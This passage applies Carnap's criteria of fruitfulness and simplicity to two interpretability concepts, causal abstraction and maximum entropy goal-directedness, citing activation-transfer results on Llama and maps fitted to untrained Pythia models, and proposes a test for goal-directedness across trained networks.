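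The best evidence for fruitfulness is that Feucht and colleagues correctly predicted what would happen when they moved activations between Llama's arithmetic tasks. The result covers only one model and a few tasks, which is well short of a law, but maximum entropy goal-directedness has not yet yielded as much for any trained network.

Simplicity is the least important criterion in Carnap's scheme, because he used it mainly to choose between concepts that did equally well on the others. It matters more for causal abstraction. Eight-layer maps fitted even untrained Pythia models, which shows that a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation attributed to the network, so the definition has to limit the map's complexity.

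Maximum entropy goal-directedness has been less fruitful so far because it doesn't yet support any general laws. Researchers could look for one by scoring a range of trained networks and then changing the networks' environments. The definition would gain its first law if the high scorers kept pursuing the same outcomes and the low scorers didn't.
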